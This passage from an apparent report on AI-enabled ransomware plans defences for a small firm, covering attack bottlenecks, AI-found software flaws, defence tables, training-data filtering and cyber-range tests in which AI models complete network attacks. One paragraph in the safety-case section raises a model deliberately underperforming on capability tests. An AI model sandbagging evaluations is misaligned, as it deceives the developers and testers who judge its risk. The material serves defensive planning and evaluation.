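| Flooding a network with generic traffic | Too few easily hijacked machines and unprotected, profitable targets | Little growth |
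| Flooding a web application with realistic requests | Someone must study each site and tailor the traffic | Growth as AI agents take over the tailoring |
| Tricking many people into giving up passwords or money | Research on each target and long exchanges of messages | Growth with AI agents |
| Tricking a few valuable people in the same way | The supply of suitable targets | Possibly no growth |
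| Using one person's computer to reach a whole network | Moving between machines, gaining privileges, finding valuable data | Growth with specially trained agents; a large increase may need AGI |

The last row is closest to the ransomware group's work. Models have since carried out complete network attacks in tests without human help, so, by the institute's reasoning, that limit should already be weakening. Yet as late as November, observers had not seen attacks rise in step with AI's abilities.

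The institute could explain this by pointing to a dampener, but being able to do so is also a weakness of its method. Because the method gives no dates or numbers, the institute can say that AI has removed the bottlenecks if attacks rise, or that a dampener is at work if they don't. An analyst can make the method easier to check by naming the dampener in advance. For example, if ransomware groups are short of negotiators, victims should wait longer for replies as break-ins increase. If replies stay quick, the analyst should look for another limit.

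### Arguing that a model is safe because it fails

AI developers can use bottlenecks to argue that a model is safe to release. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable, and industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used them. An *inability* case argues that a model cannot do the dangerous thing even with its safeguards switched off. For cyberattacks, the argument goes roughly like this:

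1. The developer separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. Nobody can list the new ones in advance, so the developer promises to watch for them after release and to withdraw the model if necessary.
2. For familiar attacks, the developer describes combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests at least the easiest. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.
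3. The developer picks test tasks that stand in for the real work. To see whether a beginner could attack critical infrastructure, it might use puzzles about finding and exploiting flaws.
4. Testers establish how well people at different skill levels do without the model. The claim holds if a beginner using the model still can't perform like someone at the next level up.

The argument is persuasive when the failed step is necessary. A model that can't help anyone break in is of little use to a would-be intruder, even if it writes ransom notes well. But the step may not be necessary for every attacker. The group in our example uses flaws that are already public, so a model's failure to discover new ones would not protect the small firm. The template also measures attackers' skill but not the volume of their attacks, so an established group that attacks ten times as many firms stays at the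 same level. Goemans and colleagues leave that problem to future research.

Each step in the argument can fail, and the paper calls the possible reasons "defeaters". A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks its model does badly on. Testers might not try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. The model might also deliberately underperform, though the paper considered this very unlikely for 2024 models.

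As models improve, the evidence that they are incapable of harm disappears. DeepMind's verdict on Gemini 2.0 Flash was in effect an inability argument, and a fair one for that model. OpenAI can hardly make the same argument for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates as "Critical" for cyber capability. A developer whose model passes the capability tests has to argue either that its safeguards stop misuse (a *control* argument) or that the model will behave well although it could do harm (a *trustworthiness* argument). Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic now sorts access to its cyber-capable models into three tiers. A safety argument for those models has to depend partly on who gets into each tier.

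Access tiers can't protect a model that anyone can download. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively take an open-source model offline, so the developer needs more foresight when making its safety case. The case should also consider what people could add to the model later, because new tools and fine-tuning can enable it to pass tests it failed before its weights were public.

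### From finding flaws to fixing them

For most of the history of software, finding serious flaws was slow, expert work. In 2026 it became easy enough that checking and fixing them was the slower part. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted 100,222 new entries in the public CVE catalogue of flaws by 13 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, compares this with 48,150 in all of 2025, a figure from the tracking site CVE.ICU. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

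The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, but the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too. If 1.4% applies to both years, that number rose from about 670 to about 1,400.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses a much narrower count and also finds an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports its main figures. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. In those eight months Google recorded 141 flaws that were both newly disclosed and exploited, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, which is about two thirds more per month. These are counts of flaws, not attacks, and a criminal can use the same flaw to attack one firm or a thousand.

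So far, flaws that AI finds don't seem especially useful to criminals. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that these flaws were exploited at a slightly lower rate than vulnerabilities in general. Many of them are recent, though, so attackers have had less time to use them.

#### The dispute over Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows the new bottleneck in more detail. Since April 2026, the project has given selected organisations access to the Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects for flaws itself and keeps a public ledger of what it finds.

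VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) judges that ledger harshly. On 2 November the ledger held 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. In the previous two months it had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The figure of 217 drew press coverage, including Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

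The comparison is unfair because most of the 37,966 findings had never reached the maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after each open-source project, so they could hardly have fixed them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also found that the figure of 217 counts only entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which a patch exists. He adds that VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject.

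The dashboard gives a better picture of the backlog. Anthropic (2026) provides the November figures, and a mailing list message at Openwall (2026) preserves the May figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed a growing share of the reports, but the backlog still tripled, with new reports arriving more than six times as fast as patches. Some of the 4,458 reports may not need a patch, because maintainers can decide that a report is wrong or unimportant. VulnCheck's broad conclusion therefore holds, but its most striking number makes the problem look worse than it is.

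Somebody has to check each report before it reaches a maintainer, and this is a bottleneck too. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. It calls human review "the rate limiting step". It then launched a scanning service for projects that opt in, and sent nearly 5,000 reports without prior review to projects that had asked for them. Skipping the review gets reports out sooner but leaves the maintainers to check them. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

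AI's severity ratings don't sort the findings very well either. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

AI could eventually clear this bottleneck by writing the patches. OpenAI's Codex agent scored 90% on patching in BountyBench, but two leading models of mid-2026 had a low success rate on a stricter test. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave them six complex, high-impact flaws and counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known route of attack and broke nothing else. Six difficult flaws are weak evidence about ordinary ones, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest why maintainers can't simply accept whatever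 an AI sends them.

Large companies have moved faster. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Installing the patches is then the slow step for their customers.

#### What this means for the small firm

A patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Google thinks criminals may be using AI to make this comparison, and finds that fast attacks on known flaws, more than new zero-days, explain the rise in exploitation. After the disclosure of a flaw that an AI agent had found in software from BeyondTrust, a maker of remote-access tools, Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days and five more groups within seven. Our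 firm's slowest urgent fix last year took 21 days, which could have been far too late for a flaw like this.

Software makers will also have less time to patch flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's usual wait before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change takes effect in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. A shorter wait gives attackers less time to find a flaw that its maker knows about but hasn't patched. But if the maker misses the deadline, everyone learns about the flaw before there is a patch.

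The four-phase template has no line for bottlenecks. An extra entry for the ransomware sheet could read:

> The group's *bottleneck* is probably staff time after the break-in, because exploits for public flaws are plentiful. Counting the firms that such groups entered and then abandoned would test this guess. If AI takes over that work, the *next bottleneck* is likely to be negotiating and getting paid. The firm's *own bottleneck* is the contractor, who installs patches monthly. The entry is due for *review* in March 2027, or sooner if attackers start exploiting new flaws within hours of a patch.

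## Deciding where defences should sit

Even if a ransomware group's bottleneck is its own staff time after a break-in, the steps after the break-in may not be the best place to defend. Making those steps harder might be expensive, or the group might have an easy way round the defence. A planner who wants to compare defences first needs a list of them.

### A table of possible defences

Hutchins and colleagues made such a list by pairing each of their seven stages with six verbs from US military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for example, software on the machine can detect an exploit, a patch can deny the intruder use of the flaw, and data execution prevention can disrupt the exploit once it starts. The table below gives their entries in plainer words and leaves out "destroy", for which they had none.

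| Stage | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Website traffic analysis | Firewall rules | | | |
| Weaponisation | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | | | |
| Delivery | An alert employee | Web filter | Antivirus scan on the way in | Holding traffic in a queue | |
| Exploitation | Intrusion detection on the machine | Patch | Data execution prevention | | |
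| Installation | Intrusion detection on the machine | Confining a program to one part of the system | Antivirus | | |
| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Replying very slowly (a "tarpit") | Redirecting traffic to a false address |
| Actions on objectives | Audit log | | | Limits on data traffic | Decoy machine (a "honeypot") |

Hutchins and colleagues treat an empty cell in the table as a gap to fill. They write that "completeness equates to resiliency" and suggest planning investments around the gaps. That was sensible advice for Lockheed Martin, whose intruders kept coming back with one or two things changed. But a small firm can't afford everything in the table, and the table provides no basis for deciding what to buy first.

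The table also omits backups. All six verbs describe actions against an intruder, so restoring files fits none of them. Lockheed Martin worried mostly about spies, and a backup doesn't help once a spy has copied the plans. For ransomware, the table needs a seventh column, "recover".

### Layers that start with the AI developer

Everything in the table happens on or around the target's network. BlueDot Impact's layers start much earlier. In a 2025 plan for its courses, BlueDot Impact listed five: prevent the training of dangerous models, detect dangerous capabilities, constrain what models do, withstand attacks that happen anyway, and adapt society to advanced AI. The later course outline from BlueDot Impact has three, which apply to ransomware roughly as follows:

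- **Prevent dangerous AI training.** A government stops a company from training a model that could run whole attacks by itself.
- **Constrain dangerous AI capabilities.** A developer removes hacking material from the training data, trains the model to refuse, or closes suspicious accounts.
- **Withstand dangerous AI actions.** The firm patches its portal, divides its network and keeps backups.

Almost everything Hutchins and colleagues list would fit in the third layer. BlueDot Impact teaches that layer on a national scale, with *Unit 4* readings on government emergency planning and how society could adapt to advanced AI. A small firm would therefore also need the older table from Hutchins and colleagues.

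The layers provide defence in depth, meaning several protections, so that one can fail without disaster. BlueDot compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an attack gets through only where the holes line up. Its staff think the real debate is "how thick each one should be". That is a question about where to spend money, which planners can't answer from the attack chain alone.

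### Why the chain gives no ranking

An analyst who followed the four-phase template in the running example multiplied 60% for access to AI, 10% for the breach and 30% for escalation, and got 1.8%. Here is what happens when a defence halves one step:

> access: 30% × 10% × 30% = 0.9%
>
> breach: 60% × 5% × 30% = 0.9%
>
> escalation: 60% × 10% × 15% = 0.9%

Halving the probability of any one step in an attack chain halves the probability that the whole attack succeeds, however long the chain is. If the analyst knows nothing except the chain, a defence that halves the probability of the first step is worth as much as one that does the same for the last.

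A cut of 5 percentage points lowers the attack's total probability more when it is made at a less likely step. Cutting the chance of a breach from 10% to 5% halves the total, but cutting the chance of access from 60% to 55% lowers it by only a twelfth. Planners should therefore compare defences by the share of attacks each one stops at its step.

The tie breaks once the analyst includes attackers who don't have AI. In the example's invented figures, 600 attempts with useful AI help lead to 18 successes, and 400 without it lead to 4.

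| Change | Successes with AI | Successes without AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Half as many attempts have AI help | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Breaches half as likely on both routes | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Escalation half as likely on both routes | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Breach and escalation both half as likely | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

When 300 attempts lose their AI help, the groups behind them go back to older methods, which work 1% of the time, so they still produce 3 successes. The older methods are a fallback route, another way for an attacker to reach the same goal when one step is blocked. If the groups gave up instead, the total number of successes would be 13.

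Restricting access cannot bring the total below 10 in this example, because 1,000 attempts without any AI would still succeed 10 times. Even to reach 11, developers would have to cut the attempts with AI help from 600 to 50. Defences against the breach or escalation could bring the total below 10, provided they work against attackers both with and without AI help.

The 5.5 in the last row also depends on the assumption that the two measures are unrelated. Suppose that breaches become half as likely because half of the firms start patching perfectly, and that escalation becomes half as likely because half of the firms divide their networks perfectly. If the same firms do both, the other half remain as exposed as before and suffer 11 successful attacks. If each firm does exactly one of the two, there are no successful attacks. In practice, a firm that patches well probably divides its network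 well too, so the true figure is likely to be nearer 11.

### When one weakness defeats two layers

Layers can also fail together because of how the attacker works. Suppose two defences each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so 1% of attacks get past both.

Now suppose that one method, used in 5% of attacks, always defeats both. Each defence still misses 10% overall, so each must miss a further 5 in every 95 of the remaining attacks, or about 5.3%. The share that gets past both is:

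> 5% + 95% × (5.3% × 5.3%) ≈ 5.3%

That is more than five times the first answer, although each defence looks just as good when tested separately. Adding a third defence that the same method defeats would reduce the share of attacks getting through only to about 5.0%. Removing the shared weakness, so that the two defences missed attacks using that method no more often than any others, would reduce it to about 0.3%.

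Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods for making AI systems safe. Ten methods that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincided. Dung and Mai examined seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these weaknesses. They argue that researchers should often favour a less reliable method if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

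The ransomware numbers support this. If the second defence missed 30% of attacks, three times as many as before, but was independent of the first, 3% of attacks would get past both, compared with 5.3% for the better defence with the shared weakness.

Our small firm has at least two common causes of failure. One is the shared administrator account, which defeats three defences at once. Another is the contractor, who both installs the patches and reads the alarms. While the contractor is on holiday, the firm is slower to close holes and to notice anyone using them. An attack chain can hide this shared dependence, because patching and monitoring belong to different steps and look like separate defences.

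Access to AI is hard to restrict because an attacker needs only one model. If three equally useful models each refused 90% of the groups that tried to misuse them, and the refusals were independent, 27% of groups would still get help from at least one. If one of the three had no safeguards, every group would get help.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Developers seldom publish what an early defence achieved. Moonshot did so in October 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that AISI later found comparable to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. Moonshot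 removed both before releasing the weights, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system). Each model saw the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to build a working exploit. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

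| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, or about a tenth of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than its predecessor, so it lost about a sixth of the gain. Most of the skill evidently came with general coding ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

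The loss is smaller still for attackers, who can switch to DeepSeek's model, the best-scoring open model on this test at 85.7%. If Moonshot had released the unfiltered version, the best score would have been 90.5%. The removal therefore lowered the best score available to criminals by about 5 points, roughly half the drop Moonshot measured on its own model. Achieving the full drop would require a similar removal at DeepSeek.

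Moonshot had the modest aim of not letting an open model raise the limit of what attackers can do, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also wants defenders to have the model, for example to check old code that rarely gets a security review, but the removal makes the model worse at some of that work too. Maier considers the published comparison valuable and suggests asking other developers to report the same one.

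The score is also still high compared with what a weakly defended firm can resist. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, according to British and American government testers, the earlier Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once someone directed it and gave it a way in. K3 could do this even though it solved only a third of Moonshot's exploit tasks. A drop from 90.5% to 81% might protect a well-defended company, but probably not the one in our example.

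### The case for acting early

Moonshot's change took effect without the small firm having to do anything. It applied to every possible target at once, including firms that had no security staff or had never heard of Kimi. Only a few companies train models this capable, while a defence late in the attack chain has to reach thousands of businesses one by one.

Suppose that 10,000 firms resemble the one in the running example, that groups try to attack 1,000 of them in a year, and that each successful attack costs $500,000. Halving escalation at every firm would prevent 11 successes and save $5.5 million. But nobody knows in advance which 1,000 firms the groups will choose, so all 10,000 need the defence, and it pays for itself only if it costs less than $550 per firm. Halving access to AI would prevent only 6 successes and save $3 million, but a handful of developers might be able to do it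 for less than that, which could make it better value even though it stops fewer attacks.

One reply is that the $550 covers only one kind of attack. A divided network also helps against spies and saboteurs, so the firm can spread the cost over several scenarios. The $3 million saving also has a weak point, because it depends on half of the groups losing access to useful AI, which they won't if they can download an open model instead. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that when the same government testers tried Kimi K3, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks.

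Restrictions on closed models may therefore mainly delay attackers by four to seven months, the latest estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. In the example, keeping half of the groups away from AI for six months would reduce the year's successes from 22 to 19. A delay is still useful, but much of its value depends on firms using the time to improve their defences.

Removing hacking material from training data should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because it weakens the skill itself. But someone with the weights can train the model further on such material. Moonshot's test compared two models that the company had trained itself, so it doesn't show how much of the lost skill an attacker could restore, or what that would cost.

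### The case for acting late

The main advantage of late defences is that they don't depend on how the attacker got in. A disconnected backup restores the firm's files whether the group used GPT-6.2 Astra, an old script or an employee's password. Late defences work against all 22 successes in the example, whereas restrictions on AI can affect only the 12 that AI adds. Planners also don't have to forecast what next year's models will be able to do in order to use them.

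Late defences need every firm to buy, set up and maintain them, and the firms that fail to do so are often the easiest to break into. A defence at one firm may also lead the group to attack another firm instead. If the group's staff time limits how many attacks it can finish, and it has plenty of other targets, a firm with good defences mostly protects itself. The defences are still worth having for that firm, but a government that wants fewer attacks overall would get less for its money than the table of successes suggests.

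Recent tests suggest that late defences can work well but fail easily. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders in simulated networks. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, whose model was one of the defenders. The attackers ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

On a network of six machines, the attacker captured all six targets when there were no defenders. With a defender on the main web server, it still captured four, because a second server had the same weakness and gave it another fallback route, this time inside the firm's own network. With a defender on every machine, it captured none in an hour.

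The researchers repeated the test on 30 machines. The attacker captured 20 targets with no defender present and between 18 and 21 with a defender on a single machine. The reported "defence success" of 30% to 40% for single defenders is misleading because it counts every target the attacker missed, and the attacker missed ten with no defender.

Defending all 30 machines brought the number to zero, but the defenders did this by blocking so much network traffic that every server became unreachable. The top harm on our firm's sheet is two weeks without taking or shipping orders. A defence that cuts off the order system causes that harm even if no one attacks.

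Two exercises on more realistic networks gave the defender a 30-minute head start, full documentation and administrator access. The first used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Without opposition, the attacker had taken control of 11 machines in about four hours. Against the defender, it took only six in 12 hours, but those were enough to control the network. The defender had changed the passwords of ordinary accounts but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found the new passwords in the system's records, so a tool meant to add a layer of defence let the attacker get past another.

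The second exercise simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender noticed the attacker within 32 minutes, had contained the attack by 48 minutes, and lost none of the 15 machines. This is limited evidence, because the attacker had only about seven hours, and it had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the undefended version. But the attacker had gained three machines in its first four hours against the undefended version, so the defender clearly made some difference.

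An earlier study, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), gives a more precise measure of the disruption to ordinary users. AI agents defending machines in short attack-and-defence contests patched the flaw in 54.3% of cases. The success rate fell to 23.9% when the service also had to remain fully available, and to 15.2% when the agents had to keep attackers out as well. More than half of the patches therefore failed to keep the service fully running. A buyer who saw only the patching rate would expect more than three times as many complete successes as the agents achieved.

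These studies count captured targets and machines, or patched services, so they could not show how much a good backup helps. They also use AI defenders, while most small firms still rely on people, who may be slower but are perhaps less likely to overreact, for example by disconnecting every server at once.

AISI's Zero Energy range had strong controls but nobody monitoring it, and it did not stop either Astra model. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. They could sensibly stop treating a well-configured network as a barrier in itself, because it gives defenders time, which helps little if nobody is there to use it.

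### Six questions that do rank defences

Halving the probability of any step in the attack chain has the same effect on the overall probability, so a planner has to rank defences by factors the chain leaves out. The examples so far suggest six questions to ask about each defence.

The choice of defence depends partly on what it costs and who pays for it. If two defences each stop half of the attacks, the cheaper one is better. A defence that someone else pays for may be the best value, but the firm can't decide whether to put it in place.

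**What will attackers do instead?** In the example, the figure is 16 rather than 11 only because attackers have a fallback route. A defence is worth more at a step that attackers can't easily avoid, which is part of the appeal of screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A defence can prevent more incidents if it targets a step that many scenarios share. If exploited flaws start 29% of ransomware incidents, halving successful exploits would prevent about 15% of incidents at most, because attackers could still use stolen passwords. A defence that halves escalation after any kind of entry could prevent half of all incidents.

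**How quickly does the defence work?** Ransomware groups now often strike within 24 hours of getting in. Our contractor reads alarms only during working hours, Monday to Friday, so anyone who breaks in between Friday evening and Sunday morning has more than 24 hours before anyone reads an alarm. That window covers about a quarter of the week, and an intruder who knows about it can always choose to break in then.

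**Does the defence fail for the same reasons as the others?** The planner can count how many defences would fail if a single account, supplier or person were out of action.

The choice of where to put a defence should take into account how much it disrupts legitimate users through refusals, false alarms and downtime. If the disruption is too great, they find a way round the defence or switch it off, and it stops protecting the firm even though it is still officially in place.

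The table below applies the questions to the five defences that matter most in the running example. The entries are judgements about this firm, and several would change for a hospital or a bank.

| Defence | Cost | Fallback for the attacker | Scenarios covered | Speed | Shared weaknesses | Burden on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level safeguards | Nothing for the firm; developers pay | Another model, a resold account, or no AI | Most attacks that rely on AI | Already active when the attack starts | Few in common with the firm's defences | Refusals hinder security staff |
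| Patching | Contractor's hours | A stolen password, or a flaw with no patch | Entry through known flaws | 21 days at worst; should be hours or days | The same contractor reads the alarms | Short outages; a bad patch can stop a service |
| Network segmentation (dividing the network) | Moderate, mostly at the start | An account that works on both sides | Any attack that has to spread | Immediate, with nobody watching | The administrator account | Staff lose some convenient access |
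| Monitoring | High if someone is on call day and night | Quieter tools, or a faster attack | Most attacks after entry | Up to about 60 hours at weekends | The contractor; the monitoring system's own passwords | False alarms |
| Tested backups | Low: drives and a few days of staff time | Threatening to publish stolen records | Encryption and some sabotage | Four days to restore | Few, if one copy stays disconnected | Up to a week's work lost |

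Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because one bad answer can make the others irrelevant. For example, monitoring covers many scenarios but does very little at this firm on a Saturday. Segmentation works immediately against every attack that has to spread, unless the intruder has the administrator account.

### What the firm should do first

The best first measure, which the table omits, is to give the portal and the office network separate administrator accounts. This would take a few hours. An intruder who stole the portal's account could then no longer use it to switch off the antivirus program, cross the network divisions or delete the online backups. The same afternoon would be a good time to change any factory-set passwords on the monitoring system.

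Backups come next because they work against any attacker who encrypts the files, and because the firm already knows it can restore its weekly copy. Making a disconnected copy every night would reduce the work at risk from a week to a day. Staff last tested the copy in March, so it is time to test it again.

Patching faster means changing the contract and probably paying more. Taking some services off the internet may be cheaper, and KBY Technologies reports that this is also part of the NCSC's advice. A remote-login page that only three people use may not need to be public, but the customer portal does, so the firm should pay for urgent patches to the portal within a day or two.

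Round-the-clock monitoring is probably too expensive for a firm of this size. An alarm that rings someone's phone at the weekend is much cheaper, but that person would need to be allowed to disconnect the portal without asking anybody. Ideally, this would be someone other than the contractor, so that patching and monitoring no longer depend on the same person.

None of these measures makes customer records secret again after the group has copied them. Faster detection might interrupt the copying, but the simplest protection is to delete records the firm no longer needs.

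The firm has no influence over model-level safeguards and should plan as if the group has a capable model. An AI developer should put those safeguards first, since it can't patch anyone's portal. A government can pay for either kind of defence. Based on the example's figures, it should support model-level safeguards where they are cheap and cover most of the capable models, including open ones, and spend the rest of its budget helping small firms with accounts and backups. If only one developer adopts a safeguard, as with Moonshot's removal of hacking material, the government should expect a much smaller effect than that developer measures on its own model.

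## Checking the chain against exercises and real attacks

The firm based its list of measures on a written attack chain. Staff have tested only one line of that chain, by restoring the backup in March, and the rest is based on reasoning alone. Separate administrator accounts belong at the top of the list only if an intruder could use the shared account as the sheet assumes. A weekend alarm is worth having only if the person it calls responds.

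Exercises can check claims like these. In an adversary emulation, testers copy a known attacker's methods on the real network. In a cyber range, an AI model tries to complete a whole attack on a simulated network. In a tabletop exercise, people only talk through an attack and decide what they would do.

| Exercise | What it can check | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary emulation | Whether this firm's defences stop or notice known methods | How often attackers will come, or what they might do that nobody has seen before |
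| Cyber range | Whether a model can link all the steps by itself, and at what cost | How the model would do against people who fight back, unless the range includes them |
| Tabletop exercise | Who decides, how fast and with what information | Whether any technical defence works |

### Copying the ransomware group

Testers who emulate the group base their methods on reports of its earlier break-ins and agree with the firm beforehand which systems are off limits. At each step they record whether the method worked, whether anyone noticed, and how long anyone took to respond.

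This firm could give the testers the portal's account, so that they can skip the break-in and spend their time finding out how much they can reach with it. Most of the sheet depends on an assumption about how far that access extends.

Detection is worth testing even where a firm pays for it. Capstone Technologies Group's *Red Team Assessments Compare Two SOCs and BloodHound Detection Gaps* summarises red-team assessments by CISA, the US cyber defence agency, in which a tool for mapping a network's accounts evaded security teams in two sectors. Capstone sells security services and two assessments are a tiny sample, so this is better treated as a reason to run a test than as evidence about firms in general.

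A full emulation probably costs more than our firm would spend, but its contractor can do the most useful parts in an afternoon: try the portal's account on the office network, and trigger the alarm on a Friday evening with a harmless test file that antivirus programs are built to flag. If somebody responds at nine on Monday, the test will have confirmed the sheet's estimate of 60 hours.

A firm learns more from a test when its defence fails, because the failure proves that the hole exists. A defence that holds has only stopped a few people using one set of methods during the days the firm paid for. Testers also can't emulate an attacker who has left no record. This is a problem for AI scenarios, which analysts often write precisely because the record is thin.

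### Whole attacks on simulated networks

Ranges partly make up for that missing record. They also test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, which tests of individual skills can't do.

A model can do much better on narrow tests than on full attacks. GPT-6 Astra had perfect average scores on Irregular's narrow tests of network attacks and of exploiting flaws. On CyScenarioBench, where a model has to plan a full attack and recover from its own failures, Irregular reports an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The narrow and full-attack results are compatible, since a model that passed each of five steps nine times out of ten would also finish only 59% of its attacks.

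AISI's results cover three ranges. The Last Ones is an attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take people around 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on industrial controls, and Zero Energy is the newer, hardened network.

| Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
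| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The first row comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, which also reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Three runs completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. Planners can learn more from where runs stop than from the pass rate, because the stopping point marks a bottleneck, a step that AI couldn't yet do reliably.

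Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons, so the rise from 3 to 6 successes that the AI Security Institute reported for the later version of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are firmer evidence, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would achieve that less than one time in 20.

AISI spent five months on Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, cut that cost by about 60%. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If the people who built the range misjudged how long it would hold, a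 planner at a small firm should not trust a forecast that runs much beyond a few months.

The lack of defenders limits what these results show. The AI Security Institute says its earlier ranges lack features such as active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Without a penalty, a model that sets off a hundred alerts during an attack scores the same as one that sets off none. That is unrealistic for a bank with staff watching for alerts overnight, but realistic for our firm between Friday evening and Monday morning, when nobody is watching. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did include AI defenders in their experiments, and the attacker's success depended heavily on how many machines had one.

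### Talking through the attack

Unlike a cyber range, a tabletop exercise can show, up to a point, whether anyone at the firm would dare to disconnect the customer portal on a Saturday.

RAND has used its "Day After" format since the 1990s. Players deal with an imagined crisis and then return to the present to discuss what would have helped. In its Day After AGI exercises, the players act as senior US officials. In one, *Robot Insurgency*, a damaging cyberattack is under way and the players don't know at first who or what is behind it. That is a good choice because real defenders seldom start out knowing who the attacker is, which a written scenario tells its readers from the outset.

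Intelligence Rising is a longer game in which players run governments and AI companies through several years of imagined progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games. In those games, races between players were destabilising, international agreements emerged but were hard to make robust, and cybersecurity played a critical part. These patterns may come partly from the rules and the facilitators, so they are weak evidence about how governments would behave. It is still worth running other exercises repeatedly, as was done here, because a single session shows only how one group played.

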